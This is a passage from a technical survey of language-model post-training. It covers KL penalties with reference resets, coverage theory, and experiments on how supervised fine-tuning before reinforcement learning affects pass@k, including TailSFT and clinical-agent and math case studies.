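In the experiment with the larger gap, resets allowed β = 1.28, about 30 times the strength of the fixed penalty. With exact optimization, the stages would give:

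| Stages completed | Equivalent fixed β | Probability of the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.128 | 47% |
| 30 | 0.043 | 95% |

In the actual runs, the reward reached 0.99 after 2,911 gradient steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and after 520 when it was reset every 10. REINFORCE with the fixed reference took 14 times as long as the run with resets every 10 steps.

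### What the guarantees require

If each stage is solved exactly, the shortfall in average reward after T stages is at most β · log(C_start)/T, where C_start is the starting model's response coverage (larger values mean worse coverage). Raising C_start from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles this bound, so twice as many stages give the same guarantee.

In practice, stages don't reach their optimum exactly, and the errors can accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that almost the same bound holds if every stage ends within a KL divergence of 1/(64 · C_start · T² · log(eT)) of its optimum. Under the same condition, the probability of an optimal response stays at or above half its original value throughout training for most prompts. For C_start = 1,000 and T = 100, this covers at least 79% of prompts, and the permitted divergence is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Poorer coverage means a larger C_start, which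 requires each stage to end closer to its optimum.

They then bound the total cost for simplified versions of algorithms that developers use. In the table, B is the maximum size of the features and rewards, d is the number of features, and C is the starting response coverage. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm with resets | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
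| PPO without clipping | CB³/ε³ | CB³d/ε³ |
| Kimi-style regression | C^(5/4)B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) | C^(5/4)B^(7/2)d/ε^(7/2) |
| On-policy Rebel | CB³/ε³ | CB³/ε³ |

The Kimi-style method fits the log-ratio between the new and current policies to each response's reward minus the average reward. Subtracting the average introduces a bias, which requires shorter stages and makes the method less efficient. Rebel avoids the bias by taking two responses to the same prompt and fitting the difference in their log-ratios to the difference in their rewards.

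These bounds are polynomial, whereas REINFORCE with a fixed reference can need exponentially many steps. They are also roughly proportional to the starting coverage, so if SFT improves response coverage from 1,000 to 50, the bounds for PPO and Rebel fall by a factor of 20. Resets preserve and amplify the starting model's coverage, but they cannot supply responses it never produces.

The results on total resources needed assume a model with fixed features and one trainable linear layer, and a reward that is linear in the same features. Like most of this theory, the analysis leaves out token-by-token generation, and it doesn't cover tasks with several rounds of interaction. In practice, developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch of samples, too few to solve each stage as accurately as the theory prescribes.

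Huang and colleagues show that clipping, which PPO uses to limit its updates, reduces the number of samples needed when probability ratios could become large. Clipping does not replace the penalty in this theory, and whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question.

### Resets with a flawed reward model

All of these results assume the reward is correct. Resets preserve coverage of the "optimal" responses, which are those with the highest reward. If a faulty response has the highest learned reward, the same guarantee means that optimization preserves and amplifies the fault.

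The narrow reference from the first example shows how quickly this can happen. After one exact stage at β = 0.1, the faulty response has a probability of 0.05%. Resetting the reference and running a second stage is equivalent to using a fixed β of 0.05, which raises the faulty response to 99.8% and leaves the wanted one at 0.2%. The reset removes the narrow reference's protection against the faulty response, but it also removes the limit on the wanted one. With a correct reward that gave the faulty response 0, the same reset would have raised the wanted response from 2% to 99.8%.

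Collecting new human judgments between stages could reduce the danger, because people would then compare the responses that the policy has begun to favor. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath resets its reference when it retrains its reward model, but their theory doesn't cover doing both.

### Current practice with the KL penalty

In preference training, penalizing the policy for moving away from a fixed reference remains a common defense against reward-model errors. According to Lambert, the first RLHF work on language models set a target KL and used a controller to adjust the penalty's strength, β, raising it when the policy drifted too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy stayed too close. Developers now usually choose a small fixed β, such as the 0.05 used in the open-instruct training code.

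Some developers also add a likelihood term to preference optimization, as RPO does. Lambert describes a 2024 method that combines DPO with a loss on the chosen responses, so that they stay likely in absolute terms and not just relative to the rejected ones. InstructGPT instead mixed pre-training gradients into RL to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks. Lambert considers most such additions temporary aids that developers remove in the next generation of models.

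By contrast, many recipes for RL with checkable rewards have no KL penalty. Lambert attributes this to checkable rewards being much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement in their model for agentic coding. When Lambert and his coauthors developed TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, they set β to zero because a small penalty lowered reward, even though it made training collapses less severe. These collapses were failures of training stability, not evidence of coverage collapse in Huang and colleagues' sense.

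Other recipes for checkable rewards keep a penalty but update the reference during training, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did every 400 steps. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, resets its reference periodically because the penalty toward a fixed one can dominate the loss and slow learning. The Kimi recipes are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues count K1.5 and K2 among the methods with resets, but K2 has no separate KL penalty or fixed reference, and its loss measures each update against the most recent policy.

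Developers of tool-using agents have become more concerned about a different kind of drift, between the policy being trained and the one that produced the samples. The two can differ because separate software often generates the responses and trains the model, and because long tasks may finish after the weights have changed. In TMax, instability increased when tasks ran past 10 assistant turns and did not appear below five. GLM-5's and Kimi's recipes therefore exclude the gradient from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies. This keeps updates close to the model's recent behavior, much as a reset reference does, but it doesn't tie the model to its SFT starting point.

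## Experiments that add or remove a behavior before reinforcement learning

Theory predicts that later training works only if the starting model can already produce good responses, but the proofs cover simplified models and often only the worst case. A more direct test is to change what the starting model can do, keep the later training the same and compare the results. Most researchers who have tried this used checkable rewards, although an early experiment on video games used a reward learned from preferences.

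### Atari games with and without demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine games without showing them the score. Unlike language models, the agents had no pre-training. Each agent first imitated recorded human play and then played on its own. An annotator compared pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, a reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. A control agent learned from preferences in the same way but without demonstrations. In most runs, including all those without demonstrations, the annotator was a program that used the game's true score.

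Ibarz and colleagues expected that an agent exploring at random would visit few kinds of situations, so its clips would be too similar for comparisons to be informative. The feature coverage coefficient measures this problem.

Demonstrations greatly improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, which the researchers had chosen because they are hard to explore. Agents that learned only from preferences made no progress in the first two games, and giving such an agent more comparisons didn't help in Hero. Demonstrations also helped in Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. In the other five games, demonstrations made no clear difference or hurt performance, as in Enduro, where the human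 expert played poorly.

Private Eye also shows that reaching the right situations is not enough. Adding preference learning to imitation made the agent much worse, unless the reward model also trained on automatically labeled pairs that ranked the human's clips above the agent's.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a better starting policy, because the demonstrations stayed in the agent's training data throughout and the loss kept favoring the expert's actions over others. The method therefore resembles preference optimization with an added SFT loss as much as it resembles SFT followed by preference optimization.

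### Changing the probability of one response

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed how often language models produced one movie quote and then applied the same RL to each version. To make the quote more likely, they fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 20% target quote and 80% other quotes. To make it less likely, they trained the model to increase its loss on the target. During RL, a program rewarded only responses that contained the exact quote and deducted reward for extra text.

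The table gives the probability of the quote before and after RL, estimated from 10,000 samples:

| Model | Raised by SFT | Unmodified | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

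RL succeeded with every model whose probability of producing the quote had been raised beforehand and failed with every model whose probability had been lowered. Among the unmodified models, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quote almost perfectly. The two smaller models, which started below 0.5%, learned much less. At its starting probability, Qwen2-7B would produce the quote in about 44% of 16-sample groups, compared with 7% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B might have learned more in a longer run, since its probability had already risen twentyfold. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, learned nothing without SFT because it never produced the quote.

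This is strong evidence that starting probability can determine whether RL works, but the task is artificial because only one response is acceptable and the demonstrations contain that exact response. Ordinary prompts have many good answers, and their demonstrations rarely include the one that RL will later reward.

Clay and colleagues ran a similar test on one problem from the AIME 2025 math competition, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. They raised or lowered the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would solve it, and measured the results on 128 samples:

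| | Raised by SFT | Unmodified | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After RL, reward for the answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After RL, with partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

When only the final answer is rewarded, the results follow the same pattern as in the movie quote experiment. But the starting probability doesn't predict the outcome by itself. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% on the quote and mastered it, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% on the math problem and stalled near 10%. The models and tasks differ, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold for both.

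### Partial credit

For the partial-credit runs, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution for five steps, such as finding the relationship between x and y. Together the steps were worth up to 0.6, with later steps worth more, and a correct answer earned 1. This let the unmodified model learn from incomplete solutions, and its accuracy rose to roughly match the raised model's. The gap between 92.2% and 86.7% is seven samples out of 128.

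The lowered model also learned from partial credit. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, although it never gave the correct answer. A solution could earn at most 0.6 without that answer, and the researchers gave the same reward for answering 118, which counts the solution x = y = 0 twice. The model had therefore probably recovered most of the reasoning but still avoided the answer that training had suppressed.

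In the movie-quote task, Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for similarity to the target, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. This raised the final probability from 10.0% to 48.8% for the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.7% to 7.0% for Qwen2-1.5B, but Qwen3-8B stayed at zero.

In Clay and colleagues' experiments, partial credit let models that started between about 0.3% and 4% learn to produce the target, but no model that started at a measured 0% did. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that sufficiently dense and accurate rewards can teach behavior with vanishing support in the starting model. They show that graded feedback can reduce how much coverage RL needs, as the theory of the base-model barrier predicts for accurate rewards at every token, but not that it can replace coverage. Partial credit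 also requires knowing what the intermediate steps look like, and Clay and colleagues could design theirs around a single problem.

They also found a possible benefit of SFT separate from coverage. They trained the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts. Such rewards contain no information and eventually spread a model's probability over arbitrary text. This spreading began later in the SFT checkpoint than in the base model, and later still in the DPO checkpoint. The SFT checkpoint's benchmark scores collapsed after about 400 steps. SFT may therefore make a model more resistant to noise in the reward, which is one thing developers could mean when they say SFT makes RL stable.

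### Removing emergencies from the demonstrations

Real demonstration sets are more likely to be missing a kind of case than a single sentence. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this kind of gap with MedGemma-4B, a medical language model, and simulated patients. The model sees an incomplete case of chest or abdominal pain and has at most 12 turns to ask questions and then choose one of five actions. Each question is about one of 18 possible findings and lowers the reward by 0.03 points. High-risk patients need emergency treatment, and the model usually has to ask several questions to recognize them. The reward can be checked because each simulated patient's condition is known.

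Murphy and Saenz fine-tuned the model on example conversations but left out some or all of those with high-risk patients. When they left out all of them, the model never chose emergency treatment in any sampled conversation, so they did not try RL because there was no successful behavior to reinforce. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its samples, and they tested two kinds of RL on this version.

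The table gives results for 200 new patients, 14 of them high-risk. A success is a conversation that scores within 0.03 of the best possible strategy, so the success columns are similar to pass@12.

| | Average reward, all patients | Average reward, high-risk | High-risk patients with a success in 12 samples | Low-risk patients with a success in 12 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with 30% of high-risk examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 100% | 92% |
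| Then RL with credit for informative questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 14% | 45% |
| Then RL with separate training for asking and deciding | 0.292 | 0.040 | 36% | 16% |

This starting model handled high-risk patients badly on average, but it succeeded with each of them at least once in 12 attempts. Under a simple coverage account, that was enough for RL to make such successes common. RL improved the average high-risk conversation, but near-optimal conversations became rare. One method taught the model to ask too few questions and the other to ask too many. Murphy and Saenz suggest that RL reinforced strategies that were easier to reach than the missing one.

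The study therefore gives only a weak reason to doubt that coverage is sufficient. Both methods used training rewards that differed from the evaluation reward, and both lowered the average reward across all patients. Murphy and Saenz did not try ordinary GRPO on this version, and they ran each method with only one random seed. If high-risk patients were as rare in training as in the test set, most of the training signal would have come from other patients.

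In another task, reviewing medication refills, SFT added a behavior and RL then weakened it. The untrained model had no successes on the seven high-risk patients, and after SFT it had at least one on each. Ordinary GRPO then raised the average reward over all patients from 0.318 to 0.431, but the high-risk average fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The model had learned to ask fewer questions, 1.3 per patient instead of 2.8. It still succeeded at least once in 12 samples on each of the seven high-risk patients, so a pass@12 score would not have changed.

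### Skipping SFT at different stages of pre-training

Bansal and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout the pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model to vary how much it had learned before RL. From each checkpoint, they ran RL directly, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, all on the same math questions. The main SFT runs used one worked solution per question. RL used a checkable reward for the final answer plus a small one for format.

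On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, direct RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18% for a model pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens onward, it matched SFT followed by RL. Before that point, success depended on the random seed, and one failed run earned little more than the format reward. The reported scores come from the seeds that worked, so the early result shows that RL can work at that stage but not that it works reliably.

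On the harder MATH problems, direct RL did worse than SFT followed by RL at every checkpoint. Pre-training on math-heavy text narrowed this gap, but using a larger model did not. The coverage explanation predicts this pattern, since demonstrations should matter most when the model rarely finds a correct solution on its own. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally also had higher pass@k afterward.

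Drawing more samples should help if rare successes are the bottleneck. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 and 64 samples per question, including on questions the model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts, and found similar final accuracy. This suggests that developers can't always make up for weak coverage by sampling more, although many of these questions may have been too easy for the number of samples to matter.

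Without SFT, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but after SFT it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT, not RL itself, constrains exploration. However, SFT had raised pass@32 considerably before RL reduced it a little, and the two routes finished at about the same level on GSM8K. Direct RL had more room to improve because it started from a lower score.

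More varied demonstrations made a larger difference. When Bansal and colleagues used all of the roughly 23 solutions available per question, SFT alone had better pass@8 and pass@32 than direct RL or SFT followed by RL. Adding RL after this SFT gave the best pass@1. They also averaged an SFT update and an RL update at every step, which gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per question, but a lower pass@1. This method also preserved scores on general benchmarks, which SFT alone reduced by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

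### Can RL go beyond its starting model?

These results bear on a wider dispute over whether RL gives a model new reasoning abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that current RL with checkable rewards mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely. RL-trained models solve more problems than their starting models when each gets a few attempts, but the starting models catch up when both get many. Yue and colleagues also find that the starting models can already sample the RL-trained models' reasoning paths, and that the range of solvable problems often shrinks during training. Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's responses, can add reasoning patterns the model did not have.

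The paper on ProRL, the recipe for long training runs with reference resets, argues instead that long enough training can produce solutions the starting model does not find even with many samples. Clay and colleagues cite their partial-credit results against Yue and colleagues' position, and Bansal and colleagues cite the rise in pass@32 after direct RL.

A rise in pass@32 is weak evidence of a new ability. If a correct solution has a probability of 0.001, it appears in 32 samples about 3% of the time. Raising its probability to 0.1 raises pass@32 to 97%, even though the model could already produce the solution. Yue and colleagues' claim is about what the starting model could do with many more attempts. Because a language model gives every response some probability above zero, "beyond the starting model" can only mean beyond what it produces within a stated number of samples.

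A model may also have all the skills a solution needs but never have combined them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned individual functions, such as f and g, and RL then taught it combinations it had not seen, such as f(g(x)). Qu proposes that what RL can do depends on whether the starting model can produce complete solutions within a feasible number of samples and whether it can carry out each step when told to.

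If the model can already do the individual steps and combine them, RL should mainly make its solutions more reliable. If it can do the steps but not combine them, RL may teach it to, but only if it sometimes succeeds by chance or gets help from demonstrations or partial credit. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs more supervised training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string to the left, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. The RL problems combined two to four operations, and a program rewarded only fully correct work. Before RL, Qu taught three small models one or both operations, sometimes with 100 or 300 examples of combinations. The table gives pass@1 on new problems before and after RL, averaged over three RL runs:

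| Taught before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation and 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation and 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations and 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both operations and 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

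The two Qwen models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but this was not enough for them to learn combinations. Gemma did learn combinations, apparently from a few early successes. Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A test on 150 other problems had missed these successes, so Gemma had seemed to learn from nothing. An apparently new ability can therefore start from successes too rare for a normal evaluation to detect.

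The experiment supports complete solutions as a better predictor than individual skills, but Qu acknowledges that it does not establish whether measuring the skills as well adds any predictive power. Knowing the skills did seem to make demonstrations more effective, since 100 combinations helped every model that knew both operations and none that knew only rotation. Measuring a skill on its own can also mislead, because after 300 combinations, models that had never practiced the addition step separately could use it within a solution but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone.

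Research on both sides of this dispute finds that demonstrations help. Yue and colleagues find that demonstrations can give a model reasoning it lacked, and in Qu's experiment, demonstrations enabled RL to reinforce combinations the model had never produced before.

### The missing comparison for human preferences

None of these language-model experiments shows how much SFT contributes to later preference optimization. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) come closer in *InverseRLignment*. They applied DPO directly to GPT-2, using human preferences about harmlessness, and to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using human preferences about helpfulness. They also trained the same models with SFT on GPT-4's responses, and scored the results with public reward models.

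SFT on the preferred responses from the human comparisons barely improved either model, while SFT on GPT-4's responses worked much better, especially for harmlessness. DPO also worked better on pairs that treated a GPT-4 response as preferred to one of the model's own than on the human comparisons. This suggests that the quality of the responses mattered more than whether people had compared them. But Sun and van der Schaar did not run SFT followed by DPO, so their results don't show whether SFT improves what DPO can achieve. InstructGPT's main comparison includes PPO after SFT but not PPO without it.

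Preference optimization may need less coverage than the results with checkable rewards suggest, because a learned reward model's graded scores can act like the partial credit in Clay and colleagues' experiments. But this works only if the reward model ranks poor responses correctly, and a model without SFT may produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

A direct test would run the same preference optimization from a base model and from an SFT version of it, but the result could depend on which model writes the responses that people compare. If the SFT model writes them all, the reward model will probably be less accurate on the base model's responses, which would handicap the base model for reasons unrelated to its ability to find good answers. If each model writes its own, any advantage for SFT could come from more informative comparisons as well as from a better starting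 policy. Running the test both ways would help separate these two effects.

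## Experiments on how supervised fine-tuning narrows coverage

SFT can make a model more accurate on average while reducing the number of problems it can solve given repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its samples before SFT, and afterward solves the first in 30% and the second in only 2%.

| | First problem | Second problem | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before SFT | 10% | 10% | 10% |
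| Accuracy after SFT | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| pass@16 before SFT | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| pass@16 after SFT | 99.7% | 28% | 64% |

The pass@16 figures assume independent samples. Before SFT, sixteen samples usually solved the first problem already, so tripling its accuracy adds only 18 percentage points to its pass@16, while the second problem's pass@16 falls by 54 points. The model after SFT does better than the original with up to seven samples and worse with eight or more. This reversal could not happen with only one problem, because its pass@k would always rise with accuracy.

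### More epochs, fewer solvable problems

Chen, Raventós and colleagues observed this pattern in a real model in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025). They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, training it to give the answer without any reasoning, and tested it on 500 others.

| Epochs | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@k, k ≈ 4,000 |
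|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The paper's explanation is overconfidence. With each epoch, the model gave more probability to its most likely answer, and only some of those answers were correct. When the most likely answer is wrong, further samples mostly repeat it.

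Easy problems contributed most to the damage. The researchers calculated how an update on unseen training problems of each difficulty level would change a test loss based on pass@256. Early in the first epoch, problems of every level helped. Near the end of that epoch, the second-easiest level no longer helped, and the easiest made the loss worse.

They therefore replaced the SFT loss with one that stops rewarding confidence once repeated sampling would find the answer. If p is the model's probability of the demonstrated answer, their Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO) loss is

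−log(1 − (1 − p)^N),

the negative log-probability that N samples include the answer. Its gradient equals the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

At N = 1, the loss is the ordinary SFT loss. At N = 256, an answer with probability 0.001 keeps 88% of its SFT gradient, one with probability 0.01 keeps 21%, and one with probability 0.05 keeps almost none.

The problem was much milder when the demonstrations included reasoning, as they usually do before RL. With ordinary SFT on worked solutions, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then slipped only to 60.9% after five. Here p is the total probability of reaching the answer by any chain of reasoning, which the researchers had to estimate by sampling. With N = 64, DCO reached a pass@64 of 64.3% after five epochs, but its pass@1 was lower (7.8% against 9.9%).

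Extra breadth can also lower the success rate. For computer-checked proofs, Chen, Raventós and colleagues applied the loss to each proof step, which stops the model's confidence in any step from rising far above a chosen level. At a level of 1/8, a four-step proof has a probability of about 1 in 4,000, so the roughly 4,000 attempts they allowed could plausibly find it. At 1/32, the probability is about 1 in a million. On the MiniF2F collection of theorems, the success rate was 37.4% with ordinary SFT, 39.5% at 1/8 and 37.4% at 1/32. Five models trained at different levels together solved 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model given the same total number of attempts. These experiments measured only repeated sampling, with no RL afterward.

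Li and colleagues' *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same weakness with a method based on maximum entropy, which favors spreading probability widely. The simplest such loss subtracts λ times the entropy of the model's responses from the SFT loss. If there are two possible responses and every demonstration shows the same one, ordinary SFT pushes its probability toward 100%, while this loss with λ = 0.5 keeps it at about 90%. However, the entropy term rewards any variety, including among wrong answers.

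### How TailSFT filters demonstrations

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, keep the ordinary loss and change which demonstrations it applies to:

1. Before training, they record the starting model's average loss per token on every demonstration.
2. At each training step, they compute the current loss on each demonstration in the batch and subtract the recorded one.
3. They drop a set share of the batch, choosing the demonstrations whose loss has fallen the most.
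4. They update the model on the rest.

The reasoning comes from the coverage profile. If the model already underweights a response by less than a factor of N, making that response more likely doesn't improve the profile at N, but it can take probability from other useful responses. The true probabilities are unknown, so the method uses the fall in loss instead. A demonstration dropped at one step can return later if the model starts to forget it.

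In the two-problem example, TailSFT would drop demonstrations similar to the first problem once the model had learned them well. If accuracy on the two problems then ended at 20% and 8%, instead of the 30% and 2% from ordinary SFT, mean accuracy would be 14% instead of 16%, but mean pass@16 would be 85% instead of 64%.

Malladi and colleagues first tested filtering on a version of the graph task from *The Coverage Principle*. The demonstrations again follow two rules, one common and one rarer, that the model struggles to tell apart. Each graph has eight valid paths. The pre-training data shows one of them at random, and the reward accepts only the path that the demonstrations would take.

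A model that always followed the more common rule would have a good pass@1, but more samples would never improve its score. A model that split its probability evenly between the two rules' paths would have a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. The results followed this pattern. Standard SFT had the best pass@1 and the lowest loss, but all three filters had a much better pass@8.

TailSFT did slightly worse on this task than the filters that ignored the pre-trained model. That model gave all eight paths about the same probability, so comparing losses with their starting values added only noise.

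### What the TailSFT theorem assumes

The comparison with the starting model should help when that model already has useful preferences, and the theorem assumes that it does. The theorem's setting has no prompts. The target policy is the starting model with every incorrect response removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum of the penalized objective approaches this policy as β approaches zero. The theorem also assumes that if several policies minimize the training loss, training finds the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

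The filter in the theorem stops training on a response once its probability reaches c times its starting value. With the best choice of c, the resulting coverage profile is at least as good as that of standard SFT or of a filter that uses one probability cutoff for all responses, and sometimes better. Standard SFT does badly in this setting because it drives the probability of any correct response missing from the data to zero, even if the starting model often produced that response.

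Suppose 10% of the starting model's responses are correct. The target then gives each correct response 10 times its starting probability, so the starting model's coverage profile is already zero at N = 16. The best filter at that N has c = 1, so it skips every demonstration and leaves the model unchanged. At N = 5, the best filter doubles the probability of the correct responses in the data, but correct responses missing from the data remain uncovered. The theorem shows that filtering can preserve coverage, but it gives little reason to expect filtered SFT to add much.

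### Results on Olmo 3

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model separately on one set of math demonstrations and three sets of programming demonstrations. They tested each resulting model on several benchmarks, for a total of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark.

Seventeen of these have scores for the base model. Ordinary SFT lowered pass@16, a sign of narrower coverage, in 11 of the 17, and in nine of those 11 it also raised pass@1. A few of the drops were under one point. The drop was larger on CruxEval-I, where the model has to find an input that makes a program return a given output. SFT on the programming dataset BigCode raised pass@1 there from 25.7% to 29.8% but lowered pass@16 from 70.5% to 61.7%.

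TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than standard SFT in 15 of the 18 combinations, while pass@1 rose in nine and fell in nine. The largest gain, 16.8 points, was in predicting programs' outputs after training on BigCode. On CruxEval-I, TailSFT reached 65.8%, recovering less than half of the coverage lost through SFT on BigCode.

The researchers then ran GRPO with checkable rewards and no KL penalty, starting from matched pairs of checkpoints. The table shows the BigCode models' results on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks.

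| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.8% | 75.9% |
| Standard SFT | 53.0% | 74.7% |
| TailSFT | 51.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard SFT, then GRPO | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| TailSFT, then GRPO | 73.5% | 78.7% |

TailSFT models started RL with a lower pass@1 than standard SFT models but finished 1.2 to 3.9 points higher in all five comparisons, two on math and three on programming. GRPO moved pass@1 close to each model's starting pass@16, while pass@16 itself hardly changed. On the hardest MATH problems, however, RL also raised pass@16, from 66% to 84% after standard SFT and from 69% to 87% after TailSFT.

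Part of the BigCode gain probably comes from TailSFT's lower learning rate (the size of each update), which was 0.00002, compared with 0.00003 for the standard model. When both use 0.00002, TailSFT's advantage in pass@16 on MBPP+ shrinks from 4.1 to 2.1 points. At 0.00001, standard SFT without a filter reaches 79.5%, above TailSFT's 78.8%, although its pass@1 is four points lower. Filtering may therefore not be the only way to get the benefit, though the researchers report no RL run from that checkpoint.

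The same learning-rate mismatch affects all ten BigCode and Magicoder comparisons, including the one with the largest gain. TailSFT raised pass@16 in five of the other eight, where the learning rates match. It also finished 1.2 to 2.6 points ahead in the three RL comparisons that started from models trained with matching learning rates. These matched comparisons are better evidence for the filter itself. The reported uncertainty comes from repeated sampling, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

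### The coverage ratio

Filtering doesn't always help, so Malladi and colleagues propose a way to predict when it will. It requires only the base model and one ordinary SFT run. They take the problems for which the base model's pass@16 is between 5% and 95%, use each model's accuracy on each problem to estimate its pass@16 under independent sampling, and compute

coverage ratio = (sum of all decreases after SFT) / (sum of all increases after SFT).

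In the two-problem example, the base model's pass@16 is 81% on both problems, so both count toward the ratio. SFT raises pass@16 by 18.2 percentage points on the first problem and lowers it by 53.8 points on the second. The ratio of lost to gained coverage is therefore about 3, even though mean accuracy improves.

A ratio above 1 predicts that TailSFT will preserve or improve coverage relative to standard SFT. In the 11 of 18 combinations with such a ratio, TailSFT raised pass@16 in ten and left it unchanged in one, measured on the problems that count toward the ratio. A ratio below 1 predicts little, because TailSFT raised pass@16 in four of those seven combinations and lowered it in three.

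The ratio is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. It was 7.6 on the AIME competition problems, where TailSFT gained 10 points, and 2.9 on predicting program outputs after BigCode training, where TailSFT gained 29 points. Only 16 problems counted toward the AIME ratio, so it is uncertain. The researchers evaluated the diagnostic on the 18 combinations that motivated it, and it still needs a test on new ones. Since the ratio measures only the damage from ordinary SFT, a high value could equally be a reason to lower the learning rate.

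### Which SFT measurements predict results after RL

If SFT can raise accuracy and still produce a worse starting point for RL, developers need a measure other than accuracy to choose between SFT models. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO on math problems, and checked which measurements taken after SFT predicted the models' average score on seven math benchmarks after RL.

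The most accurate SFT model was often not the best after RL. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, repeating the same demonstrations improved SFT accuracy for up to four epochs, but post-RL results stopped improving after two. SFT raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base by a large margin, but more SFT led to worse scores after RL. Training the Mistral model on only the shortest demonstrations improved it faster than training on a random selection, but led to a significantly lower score after RL.

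The table gives Spearman rank correlations between each measurement and the score after RL. A value of 1 means that the measurement ranked the models in the same order as their scores after RL.

| What varied in SFT | Model | pass@1 | Loss on held-out demonstrations | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
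| Which examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The coverage explanation predicts the success of pass@64. If RL mostly makes the model reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, the number of such problems should predict the result of RL better than average accuracy does.

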